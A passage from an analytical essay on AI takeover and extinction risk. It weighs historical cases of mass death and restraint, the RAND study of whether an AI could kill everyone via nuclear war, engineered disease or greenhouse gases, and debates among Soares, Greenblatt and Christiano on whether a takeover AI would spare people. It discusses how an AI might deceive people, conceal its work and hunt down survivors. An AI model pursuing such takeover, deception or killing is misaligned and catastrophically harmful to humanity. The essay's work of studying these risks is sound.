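A better test is to look for times when leaders had similar motives and opportunities but held back. Two of the cases allow this comparison. Rome could have destroyed Carthage in 201 BC but made peace, and the Qianlong emperor could have destroyed the exhausted Torghuts in 1771 but gave them pasture. The gap in power was enormous both times, but the people in charge held different beliefs about what they would gain from the survivors or suffer at their hands than they did when they chose destruction.

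The count by Esteban and colleagues is also evidence of restraint. About two-thirds of the civil wars on their list had no mass killing, even though a civil war gives a government an enemy and an excuse. It would be stronger evidence if it covered only wars in which the government could have killed on that scale, since some governments are too weak to try. The historian Norman Naimark, in a comment on *Final Solutions*, notes that Valentino also examined cases without large massacres or genocide.

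In *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015), the political scientist Scott Straus compares Rwanda and Darfur, where genocide took place, with Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal, where it did not. Côte d'Ivoire had many of the usual warning signs after 2002, including a civil war divided partly along ethnic and religious lines, militias, hate speech in the media and a president who refused to leave office. People committed massacres, but the violence never became a sustained campaign to destroy a group.

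Straus attributes much of the difference to what he calls founding narratives, the stories that leaders tell about whom the state belongs to. Rwanda's leaders had long said that the state belonged to the Hutu majority, so in wartime they could present Tutsi civilians as an enemy within. Côte d'Ivoire's first president had promoted the idea of a country where many peoples, including immigrants, belonged, and that idea still influenced later politicians. The economy also gave leaders a reason for restraint, because the cocoa farms relied heavily on migrants and people from the north.

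It is hard to separate the effect of a story from the effect of the cocoa when comparing only five countries. Leaders may also adopt an inclusive story because they already depend on the people it includes. But Straus's cases are evidence that an armed conflict, a frightened government and a vulnerable group are not enough to produce a genocide. Some leaders in that position want to keep the other group in the country, and others find that too many of the people they rely on would refuse to help remove it.

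## Destruction as a side effect of conquest and resource use

The Spanish rulers of Mexico and Peru wanted living subjects who would pay tribute, work in the mines and become Christians, but the Indigenous population still fell by roughly nine-tenths within about a century of the conquest. Leaders who hold back from killing, as Côte d'Ivoire's did, protect people only from dangers the leaders control.

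### Mexico and Peru after the Spanish conquest

Nobody counted the population of the Americas before the Spaniards arrived, so every estimate of its decline depends on a disputed starting figure. Newson (1993), in *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650*, reports estimates for 1492 ranging from 8.4 million to 112.5 million, and thinks one of about 54 million would probably have the most support. Koch, Brierley and Maslin (2019) reviewed the evidence in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*. Their summary for PRI (2019), an American radio network, puts the deaths by the early 1600s at 56 million, about a tenth of the world's population.

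Estimates for the two conquered empires vary nearly as much. *Columbus and Pandemic Contagion*, from the Royal Society of Canada, gives an especially wide range for Mexico. *The Americas Join the Global Web*, a W. W. Norton history textbook, gives a higher figure for the Andes than Newson does for Peru.

| Region | Before the conquest | Later population | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru (Newson) | 9 million | 600,000 in 1620 | 93% |
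| Andes (W. W. Norton) | 12–15 million | Under 1 million by 1630 | Over 90% |
| Central Mexico (Newson) | 10–25 million | About 1 million | 90–96% |
| Mexico (Royal Society of Canada) | 4.5–25.2 million | 730,000 in 1620–25 | 84–97% |

Even the lowest starting figure for Mexico implies that five people in six were gone.

Disease probably killed most of them. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) attributes 5 to 8 million deaths to the smallpox epidemic of 1519–20, and another 7 to 17 million to epidemics of *cocoliztli* (Nahuatl for "pest") that began in 1545 and 1576. These tolls make sense only if Mexico started with far more than 4.5 million people. Acuna-Soto and colleagues suspect that *cocoliztli* was a local fever, carried by rodents and made worse by drought, rather than a disease the Spaniards brought. Its cause is still unknown,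 according to a later genetic study, *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico*.

The demographer Massimo Livi Bacci doubts that disease explains everything. In *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe* (2003), he supposes that smallpox infects all 1,000 members of a population that has never been exposed to it, and kills half. The 500 survivors are immune for life, so when smallpox returns ten years later it can infect only the children born since, about a third of the population. If it kills half of those children, 417 people are left. Six such epidemics in fifty years leave 202 people, a fall of 80 percent. If smallpox kills 30 percent of those it infects instead of half, 415 people are left. Both results exaggerate the damage, because an epidemic rarely reaches everyone. A fall of more than 90 percent therefore requires other diseases as well, or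 something that stopped the survivors from replacing the dead.

Spanish rule did a good deal to stop Indigenous populations from recovering. Under the *encomienda* system, the Crown gave individual colonists the right to demand tribute and labour from a group of Indigenous people. Men who spent months in the mines were away from their wives and fields. Officials also moved scattered families into larger villages to make them easier to govern, and infections spread faster there. Labour drafts spread disease further by bringing together men from many communities and then sending them home. Newson points out that a population shrinking by only 1 percent a year halves in 70 years.

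Forced labour did the most damage on Hispaniola, the Caribbean island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share. Livi Bacci thinks 200,000 to 300,000 Taíno people probably lived there in 1492. By 1514 there were about 26,000, and only a tenth of those counted were children under 14. The first recorded smallpox epidemic came later, in 1518.

Livi Bacci illustrates the burden with 3,000 colonists living among 150,000 Taíno who grew just enough to feed themselves. If 12,000 Taíno dig for gold instead of farming, the island produces 138,000 rations. If each colonist uses three times as much food as a Taíno, the colonists take 9,000 of these, leaving 129,000 for the 150,000 Taíno. His own formula also includes the food of those who support the colonists and miners, and gives a 36 percent loss for everyone else. The same demands would have little effect on a Taíno population ten times as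 large.

Mexico had about 3.3 million Indigenous people and 20,000 colonists in 1570, and its farmers had long produced a surplus for their own rulers. On the same assumptions, feeding the colonists took only about 3 percent of what the country produced. Hunger caused by the colonists' demands may have been terrible in some districts, but it can't account for the fall in population across Mexico as a whole.

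War contributed less than disease to the population decline over the whole period, though it contributed more in Peru than in Mexico. Epidemics and a civil war among the Inca had weakened Peru before Francisco Pizarro arrived with 168 men in 1532. The conquerors then fought one another, using Indigenous troops. Livi-Bacci (2006), in *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest*, considers civil war the main cause of Peru's population decline in the first two decades of Spanish rule. He also observes that the Guaraní of Paraguay flourished despite repeated epidemics.

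Spanish colonists deliberately killed and enslaved people, but the Crown had no plan to empty its richest provinces. In 1542 it banned the enslavement of Indigenous people and began to regulate their labour, partly because it was running out of workers. Olson's stationary bandit model requires a ruler who knows what is killing his subjects and can make his agents stop it, but the Spanish Crown could not reliably do either.

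An AI that had taken over would probably understand the side effects of its actions far better than the Spaniards understood smallpox, so if people died, the reason would more likely be indifference than ignorance. Epidemics also become less deadly as the survivors acquire immunity. Mexico's Indigenous population began to recover in the 1620s and 1630s, though Peru's did not until after 1750. People can't develop immunity to a lack of farmland or breathable air.

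### Habitat loss and invasive species

People have wiped out many animal species without wanting them dead. Suppose each pair of a certain bird needs 50 square kilometres of forest, so a forest of 5,000 square kilometres supports 100 pairs. If farmers clear nine-tenths of the forest, ten pairs are left, and one bad winter could kill them all.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, cite the mass extinction that human activity is now causing as an example of such unintended destruction. They are responding to the hope that humans and AI systems will reach a mutually beneficial agreement. Such arrangements exist in nature, where a predator that eats all its prey will starve. But predators and prey live in different ways, whereas developers design AI systems to do what people do. Bengio and colleagues therefore prefer to compare AI systems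 to an invasive species, which competes with a native one for the same niche. A native species facing a much better competitor tends to end up in "a diminished role, if it survives at all".

That wording covers both disempowerment and extinction, but the comparison supports disempowerment better. An invasive squirrel harms a native one by eating the food it needs. An AI system can take an accountant's job without consuming her food, so she goes hungry only if she has no other income and nobody feeds her, which depends on who owns the land and what they want. Humans also live in almost every climate, can see a competitor coming, and can bargain with it or fight it. Unlike the squirrels, they decide whether to create the competitor, which is why Bengio and colleagues propose building AI that explains the world instead of pursuing goals in it.

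In another respect the comparison is too reassuring. An invasive squirrel needs air, water and mild temperatures, but machines might flourish on a planet where no squirrel could live.

### An AI economy that outgrows the Earth

Suppose AI systems have taken over and can run mines, factories and power stations without people. They use much of what they produce to build more machines, so the economy keeps doubling. Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, so if growth continued long enough, the planet would become too hot for people. Mines and solar panels could also cover the farmland.

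Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that this expansion would kill everyone if the AI systems held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive. He mentions boiling the oceans and taking apart the biosphere, or even the Earth, for energy and material.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the case at greater length in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. It could burn plants and animals, including humans, for energy. It might also surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would freeze the Earth. Soares argues that the AI would use energy from both space and the biosphere, so long as it got more energy from the biosphere than it used to collect it. This is his reply to the common objection that space contains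 far more energy than the Earth's living things.

Soares adds that, apart from any need for fuel, a superintelligence would have a motive to kill the people who built it, because they could build another that might threaten it. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever.

This is the choice between guarding survivors and killing them that the theories of war leave open, and several of his readers think guarding would be cheap. One calculates that even several superintelligent guards for every human would cost far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. Another suggests that the AI could just destroy people's technology, since eight billion people without computers won't build a rival. (That might still kill most of them, because they rely on modern supply chains for food.)

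### What it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares in the comments. He thinks an AI takeover might well kill billions of people, but puts the chance nearer to 50 percent than 99. He complains that Soares never asks how much an AI would gain by killing humans. Christiano guesses that it would increase the AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion.

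An AI that spared people would lose resources mainly through delay. To keep the Earth habitable, it would have to build more slowly at first and set out for other stars later. Christiano guesses that the delay would be more like a month than a year. Greenblatt thinks it would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that AI systems would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use.

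A month's delay matters at all because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. As an illustration, if everything an AI could ever reach slipped away evenly over ten billion years, the AI would lose one part in 120 billion by waiting a month. Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt derives the one-month figure from a detailed model of how an AI economy would grow, so it could be badly wrong. But even with a delay a thousand times longer, about 83 years, the AI would lose only one part in 120 million.

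If these figures are even roughly right, an AI that cared very slightly about people would spare them. In Mohseni's model, people get nothing from an AI that is wholly independent, safe from attack and indifferent, but the difference between nothing and a billionth could decide whether they live. A reader of Greenblatt's notes gives the example of an AI that gains 1,000 units of value from each star it uses and loses 1 unit for each person it kills. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for the AI as losing eight million stars. It would delay its expansion to avoid that, though it might give the survivors nothing beyond what they need to live.

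Christiano points out that humanity spends far more than a trillionth of its resources (about $100 a year) on many minor concerns, such as respecting gods that most people doubt exist. He finds it hard to see how anyone could be confident that an AI would not care even that much about the civilization that made it. An AI could also have a practical reason to spare people if someone else, such as an alien civilization it expected to meet, might reward it.

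Christiano's argument also implies that an AI with a slight wish for humans to die would act on it, since it would otherwise place almost no value on their survival.

Soares doubts that developers would get even slight concern by accident. He believes that making a very capable AI care a tiny bit about people, and keep caring after reflecting on its goals, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. Greenblatt's reader agrees, and puts the chance that an AI would have any such reason to spare people at no more than 10 to 15 percent. He argues that if developers knew how to give an AI real concern for humans, it probably wouldn't have taken over. This is a fair point about concern that developers instil on purpose, but it is weaker against Christiano's view that training produces a jumble of preferences, some of which might happen to favour people.

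### When a small motive is not enough

An AI would give up very little by sparing people only if it is patient. If it values a result 1 percent less for each month it has to wait, a month's delay loses it 1 percent of everything, which is ten million times more than a billionth, and slight concern for people would no longer be enough to make it spare them. Such an AI would also have less reason to seize power, as in Saklakov's model, and more reason to accept a deal, according to Greenblatt.

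Competition could give even a patient AI more to lose by sparing people. Suppose two equally large AI economies both double every month, and one stops growing for a month to protect the Earth. Its rival is then twice its size. If they later divide the universe in proportion to their size, the AI that waited gets a third instead of half, so sparing people loses it a sixth of the universe. The two could agree to wait together, but each might have reason to break the agreement, which is Powell's commitment problem again, and people would have no part in the agreement.

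Christiano considers conflict among powerful AI systems the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Soares does not expect a long struggle, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, Christiano's most dangerous scenario becomes less likely, and much more depends on whether the winning AI cares about people at all. Even if AI systems did not fight, people might not be safe, because the systems could divide up the Earth without including humans in the negotiations.

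An AI might also fail to act on a concern this small. Most people would pay a penny to save a rare beetle, but few builders search a site for beetles before they dig. Finding out what a tiny priority requires often takes more effort than the priority justifies. Greenblatt thinks it is possible but unlikely that AI systems would neglect humanity in this way. Minor concerns might be easier to look after in an operation large enough to rebuild a planet than on a building site.

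He also warns that very slight concern for people would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover. An AI that is still weak may think that killing people greatly improves its chance of winning, and it would value that improvement at far more than a billionth.

### Keeping people alive, or something like them

An AI could care about beings similar to humans without wanting to preserve existing humans. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans", but he expects it to build an improved copy, which he counts as killing us. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffer. Greenblatt's reader imagines another possibility, in which the AI has crude simulated humans who praise it all day.

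Greenblatt accepts that an AI with very little concern for people might destroy the biosphere and keep them in a shelter. Scanning their brains and running them as software would take even fewer resources, perhaps a trillionth of what the AI has. He counts this uploading as death for anyone who would not accept it on reflection. Two people could therefore agree about everything an AI would do and still disagree about whether humanity had died out.

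Another of Soares's readers suggests that an AI trained on human culture might acquire a general respect for the boundaries of beings that already exist, which would avoid the problem. The AI would not want to create humans, improved or otherwise, but it would leave existing ones alone, much as a person can refuse to kill a stranger without being fond of him. Making a copy would not satisfy this motive, because harming the original would still be wrong.

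It is hard to tell from how AI systems talk whether training produces anything like this. When a reader pointed out that language models seem to care about people, Soares replied that a model's ability to predict what a caring human would say is little evidence that it cares. He expects that even real concern would be for things that only resemble what people value, and that the difference would become serious once a very capable system pursued them. The reader answered that developers train these models further after they learn to predict text, which makes the models favour some kinds of answer. The reader also argued that the models' grasp of human concepts should make it easier to train them towards the right values.

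## Whether any weapon could kill everyone

An AI system with any reason to kill everyone would still need a way to do it. People live in deserts, on Arctic coasts and on islands that a ship reaches a few times a year. A weapon that killed everyone in the world's cities would still leave billions of people alive.

### What extinction demands of a weapon

How deadly a weapon is to the people it reaches matters less than whether it reaches everyone. Suppose a weapon kills every person it reaches but misses 20 isolated communities, and each of these has only a one-in-ten chance of lasting until it can rebuild. The chance that at least one of them lasts is

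1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

An attacker who hunted for survivors might cut each community's chance of survival to one in a hundred. The chance that at least one survived would then be about 18 percent. Both calculations treat the communities' fates as independent. If they all rely on the same thing, such as sunlight or imported fuel, losing it could destroy them all.

The danger also has to outlast people's stored supplies. A hazard that clears within a month kills only those who can't shelter for a month, but after ten years almost everyone would have run out of stored food. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warns that a disaster that cut off power and food would quickly make cities uninhabitable.

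Finally, the survivors must be too few to recover. Vermeer gives no calculation for his estimate that a few thousand people could revive the species, but it fits a rule of thumb that conservation biologists have used since about 1980. A population needs around 50 breeding adults to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and around 500 to keep its genetic variety over many generations. Some biologists now prefer higher numbers. The rule assumes that every adult contributes equally to the next generation, which never happens. If only one person in five counts towards the total, a population needs 2,500 people to reach the 500 threshold.

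Tasmania offers some support for this. Rising seas cut it off from the Australian mainland roughly 10,000 years before the British arrived, and its few thousand inhabitants survived without outside contact. However, they already knew how to live off their island. Most survivors of a modern catastrophe would not know how to feed themselves without shops, fuel or electricity, so a group of 2,500 might have enough genetic diversity and still starve.

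### The RAND study

The most direct attempt to answer the question is RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. The report examines whether an AI could kill everyone and leaves aside whether it would try.

Vermeer writes in Scientific American that the team started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. The team then tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change, which people often call existential dangers. A scenario counted only if it killed everyone, so the collapse of civilization or the death of nearly everyone was not enough.

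This design is sensible because one good counterexample would disprove the hypothesis. But the word "conclusively" makes a counterexample hard to find, because a plan that might well work wouldn't count. The team also didn't estimate how likely extinction is. Vermeer says forecasters often put the risk from AI between 0 and 10 percent by 2100, and he doubts that such figures help governments much.

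The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the RAND study's conclusions, which differ considerably between the three dangers.

| Danger | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The team found no plausible way | Too few warheads for so dispersed a population |
| Engineered disease | The team could not rule it out, or say whether it was likely | Communities that isolate themselves |
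| Very strong greenhouse gases | Yes, in principle, though the part AI would play is unclear | The scale of production, and the need to hide it |

### Nuclear weapons

An AI might help start a nuclear war in three ways, according to the study. A government could give AI systems a part in launch decisions, an AI could deceive leaders into ordering a strike, or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. Vermeer thinks some people would survive even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, so his argument against extinction doesn't depend on blocking any of these routes.

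ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a count of about 12,512 warheads, of which Russia holds 5,889 and the United States 5,244. That is one for every 655,000 people, or one for every 12,000 square kilometres of land, about the area of Qatar. Vermeer adds that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. The world had more than 70,000 at the peak in the 1980s, so this part of the argument could weaken if countries began building them in large numbers again.

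He also argues that an AI that aimed the weapons at the places with the most fuel to burn would still produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. This comparison offers limited reassurance, because ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that some researchers consider an asteroid of that size an extinction threat, while others expect some populations to survive.

### The dispute over soot

Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war might come from hunger. Smoke from burning cities, factories and oilfields would rise into the upper atmosphere, where rain can't wash it out, and block sunlight for years. Crops would then fail in countries that took no part in the war. Scientists call this nuclear winter. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Xia and colleagues (2022), who estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could kill over 2 billion people and one between Russia and the United States over 5 billion.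 He also cites Reisner and colleagues (2019), whose model produces less soot and spreads it less widely, so the effects are milder.

To estimate how many people a given number of warheads would kill, a researcher has to estimate how much would burn, how much soot the fires would make, how much of that soot would rise high enough to stay up, how far it would cool the Earth, how crops would respond and what people would do about it. Errors in these estimates multiply, so if four of them could each be off by a factor of two, the estimated death toll could be off by up to a factor of 16 in either direction.

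Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, explains that the US Congress authorised a study in 2021 of the environmental effects of nuclear wars, from small regional wars to large exchanges between major powers. The result was the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Its committee found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in how ecosystems and societies would respond. It recommended that US agencies support projects to compare the competing models. The National Academies excluded radioactive fallout from the assessment.

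Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee wanted less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes. That approach would help a government decide how much grain to store, but it would do less to settle whether everyone could die, because that question is about the most extreme case.

The dispute over soot matters less for extinction than for the death toll. Even five billion deaths would leave a billion people or more, at least 100,000 times as many as Vermeer thinks the species needs. If Reisner and colleagues are right, more would survive. So a nuclear war could end humanity only through some effect that these estimates omit, or by leaving the survivors too weak to cope with whatever came next.

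Researchers are still finding such effects. Soot in the upper atmosphere destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light, but the soot also blocks some of that light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates the net effect for two wars, one between India and Pakistan that produces 5 million tonnes of soot and one between the United States and Russia that produces 150 million. (The estimate of 2 billion deaths above is for an India–Pakistan war that produces much more soot.) The smaller war would cause about 5,300 to 9,800 extra deaths from skin cancer within 10 to 15 years, and up to 75,000 over the following century.

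These figures are based on the population in the year 2000, without subtracting deaths from the war itself or from famine. They are tiny compared with the estimates for hunger. The damage extra ultraviolet light would do to crops and animals could matter more, but nobody has quantified it yet.

### Islands, stores and shelters

The people most likely to survive a nuclear winter are probably on islands in the southern hemisphere, far from the likely targets and surrounded by sea that would moderate the cold. Boyd and Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, looked for island countries that could feed themselves through a severe loss of sunlight, and Australia and New Zealand were among the best candidates.

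New Zealand imports much of the fuel and many of the spare parts its farms need. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* assumes that all trade stops, even with Australia. It also leaves out food awaiting export, mostly milk powder and frozen meat, because this would not last long. If New Zealand had to feed everyone on frost-resistant crops under those conditions, it would need to grow far more of them than it does now.

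A shortage that killed most New Zealanders would be a catastrophe, but it would be far from extinction. If one in a hundred survived, about 50,000 people would be left, living close to one another on farmland.

People elsewhere might also manage better than the estimates of famine suggest. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines whether foods suited to the dark and cold could give people a balanced diet after a war that produced 150 million tonnes of soot. Making enough of these foods would depend on how much industry, energy and trade survived, and on whether governments made sensible decisions, which they often didn't during the COVID-19 pandemic.

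In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) consider shelters underground and even beyond the Earth as protection against dangers that an island can't keep out. They want a refuge to be isolated, self-sufficient and, ideally, able to work without anything from the Earth's surface. Such a shelter would protect people much better from an accident than from an enemy. Thousands of people would know where it was from building or supplying it, and a sufficiently capable AI might learn its location from their records.

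The same difference limits what we can learn from humanity's long record of survival. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long humans and their close relatives have existed, that natural hazards have less than a one in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any given year. But a hostile agent could search for survivors and attack again, which natural hazards such as asteroids don't do.

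### Engineered disease

RAND took disease more seriously than nuclear weapons, though natural epidemics alone would hardly justify that ranking. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population, and infectious disease contributed to only 3.7 percent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

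An engineered disease might not have the same limits. Vermeer and his colleagues judged that engineered pathogens could probably kill almost everyone they infected and could spread around the world quickly. They didn't call this a clear extinction threat, mainly because an AI would still have to infect communities that had cut themselves off or kill them in some other way.

How well isolation would work is uncertain. Boyd and Wilson, in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, are somewhat encouraged that islands did relatively well during the COVID-19 pandemic. But they warn that even the best candidate refuges have lasting weaknesses, and they discuss how a refuge should prepare to become more resilient. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2018) also argues that islands could protect people from many biological risks,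 though not all.

In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in existing life. They fear that these bacteria could spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. If they are right, an island that closed its borders and kept out every infected person could still lose its food supply.

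Expert estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics differ widely. The philosopher Toby Ord gives them a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming century. Snyder-Beattie and Millett, whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, consider extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, though they don't rule it out, and the philosopher David Thorstad has criticised Ord's estimate as too high. They are all judging something that has never happened, and their disagreement is a fair indication of how little anyone knows about it.

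### Greenhouse gases

Ordinary climate change did not meet RAND's test for a threat that could kill everyone. Vermeer expects people would move to wherever they could still live, even if that meant the poles. Other researchers are a little less sure. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a model in which very high carbon dioxide levels could break up an important type of cloud and warm the planet by another 8°C. Some climate researchers also complain that scientists have hardly explored the worst cases.

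Some industrial gases trap heat far more strongly than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that a few hundred million tonnes of them could leave humans nowhere on Earth to live. Moving to an island or closing a border would not protect people, because the whole planet would heat up. They call this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but add that the part an AI would play is unclear.

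The team found something that could kill everyone but didn't find that AI would make it much more likely. The amount of gas needed is less than the amount of plastic humans produce each year, so world industry could make it. The main obstacle is hiding the work, because governments monitor such gases and could shut down the factories. An AI would have to conceal both a huge industry and its effect on the climate. If it failed, it would be in conflict with humanity long before the planet became uninhabitable.

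### Several disasters at once

An attacker might use several methods together, so that none of them had to kill nearly everyone on its own. If three disasters each killed 99 percent of the people still alive, the number left would be

8,200,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 8,200.

This sum assumes that survivors of one disaster are just as likely as anyone else to survive the next. People on a remote island that escaped the first would be more likely than others to escape the second, so the total would probably be higher. But survivors would also have fewer doctors, tools and stores after each disaster, which would lower the total.

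RAND's team thinks this second effect could be serious, because even a population large enough to recover would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe and might die out later. The record of natural hazards suggests this danger is modest. If the survivors needed 10,000 years to recover, an annual risk of one in 870,000 would add up to only about 1 percent. The record may be a reasonable guide, since early humans were also few and had no industry. But it is little help in judging the risk to survivors who never learn to live without machines, or the risk in a world whose climate and soils a war has already damaged.

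### The four abilities an AI would need

The study concludes that an AI could not cause human extinction unless it had all of the following:

- an aim to cause extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep itself running without humans to maintain it

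The last of these is what Mohseni calls independence, and today it would be a severe obstacle. If most of the people who run power stations and repair data centres died, the infrastructure an AI needs would almost certainly shut down. The AI would have to keep working long after that, because killing the last isolated communities could take years. An AI that attacked too early would therefore destroy itself and leave survivors.

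Vermeer says that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, so the list includes an aim to cause extinction. He is probably right about nuclear weapons, disease and greenhouse gases, since each plan requires somebody to go after the last survivors or keep producing a gas that is plainly ruining the planet. But the industrial expansion that worries Greenblatt and Soares could make the Earth uninhabitable without anyone intending it. RAND's four abilities are therefore requirements for deliberate extinction, not for every way AI could end humanity.

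Vermeer accepts that someone could build an AI with all four items on the list, perhaps without meaning to. He notes that developers are already trying to make systems more autonomous and have seen some that can scheme and deceive. He still opposes shutting AI development down, because he thinks people value its benefits too much to give them up over such an uncertain risk. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the strongest greenhouse gases and improve surveillance for new diseases, all of which would also protect people from one another.

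### An AI that is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit organisation, objects that RAND studied the wrong stage of the conflict. Conquerors rarely take a country by killing everyone in it. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, by the Observatory's figures, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI might need even less violence if it could manipulate the news or pay people to work for it. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

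This is a strong objection to several of RAND's assumptions. The study assumes a population that is free to notice an attack, flee from it and fight back. An AI that already ruled the world would control the factories and the monitoring stations, so it would have much less to hide. It could spend decades searching for isolated communities. It could also keep people working until it had machines to replace them, which would give it the fourth ability before it harmed anyone. It might not need a weapon, because it could end a population within about a lifetime by preventing births.

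The objection doesn't address the first item on RAND's list, and the German occupation of the Netherlands shows why that matters. The occupiers deported and murdered around 100,000 of the country's roughly 140,000 Jews, while most other Dutch people survived. The Germans controlled both groups but set out to destroy only one of them. The objection also assumes that the AI would stay in power long enough to kill everyone, which a rival system or a revolt might prevent.

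The Observatory also objects that RAND examined only three methods, when a system far more intelligent than people might find others. ÓhÉigeartaigh offers some support for this, as he thinks technologies that nobody has developed yet may be the greatest direct risk of extinction. One reader replied that even a superhuman system has a limited set of tools, and asked the critics to describe a method that RAND had missed. That is a reasonable request, but failing to meet it wouldn't prove that no such method exists. Nobody in 1900 could have described a nuclear weapon in any detail, yet nuclear weapons destroyed two cities in 1945.

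## Who controls the weapons, and whether they would use them

Hiroshima and Nagasaki are still the only cities ever attacked with nuclear weapons. Even in the 1980s, when the world's arsenals were at their largest, the people who could have launched the weapons chose not to.

Capability is therefore only part of what mass killing requires. It also requires a controller with access, meaning the power to decide whether to use the weapon. The controller may be a person, an organisation, a state or an AI system. Whether it intends to kill depends on its disposition, meaning what it would choose to do with the weapon given its aims, restraints and circumstances. Extinction also requires persistence, because the controller or the weapon itself has to keep killing until no isolated community is left. RAND's list of four abilities includes an aim to cause extinction, but the study left open whether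 an AI would have one.

*Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) compares two imaginary worlds. In the first, the inhabitants have many technologies that could wipe them out, but they almost never use violence. In the second, the inhabitants are warlike but have only one such technology. The second world is much more likely to destroy itself, so counting weapons would give the wrong answer about which world is more dangerous. In the first world, the main danger is an accident.

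### Who means to kill

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* sorts its scenarios by who, if anyone, meant to kill, and gives a story for each case.

| Who means to kill | What happens in the story | Does anyone want everyone dead? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots with legal rights come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farms, and most people starve | No |
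| States | Drone fleets with automatic orders to retaliate fight until almost everyone is dead | No |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a deadly pathogen | No |
| Individuals | Small groups rehearse an attack on humanity in simulated worlds, then carry it out | Yes |
| AI systems | Systems that no longer need people use them as raw material | Only as a means |

The taxonomy counts a catastrophe as intentional even if the plan was to kill only some people and it ended up killing nearly everyone. The analogy is to the legal rule that a murderer is also guilty of murdering the bystanders he kills. So someone could think an intentional catastrophe is fairly likely without believing that any controller wants humanity to die out.

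### Deterrence and the record of non-use

Nuclear deterrence works if an attacker expects to suffer more from retaliation than it would gain by attacking. That requires enough of the victim's weapons to survive the attack. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, reports that strategists widely believe both superpowers had enough survivable weapons by the mid-1960s, largely because neither side could find all of the other's missile submarines at once. Before then, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis.

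Suppose a nuclear attack would cost a state 100, and that striking first would gain it nothing except safety. If it strikes, it loses 100 with probability r, the chance that the enemy can still hit back. If it waits, it loses 100 with probability f, the chance that the enemy strikes first. Striking pays only if

r < f.

With submarines at sea, r might be 0.95 and f only 0.05, so the state waits. If a new technology let each side find the other's submarines, r might fall to 0.1. The state would still wait if f stayed at 0.05, but the enemy now has the same reason to worry, so f rises. Once either side puts f above 0.1, it attacks. Bostrom calls this a "safe first strike" world, and thinks mutual fear could easily start a war in it that neither side wanted.

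Deterrence can't explain why a nuclear state would spare a country that can't retaliate. The United States fought for years in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, even though North Vietnam had none. Fear of China was part of the reason. Another part may have been the nuclear taboo, the widespread feeling that nobody should use such weapons at all. The war is evidence that a strong side may hold back from using its worst weapons on a weak one. But the United States had already used nuclear weapons on Japan, which had none, in the only nuclear attacks in history.

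Those attacks also show that the people who make a weapon may not control it. Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb over an unpopulated area, but by then scientists' opinions had little influence.

Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack is a shorter record than it sounds. If the risk had been 1 percent every year, the chance of getting through 81 years would have been

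0.99⁸¹ ≈ 0.44.

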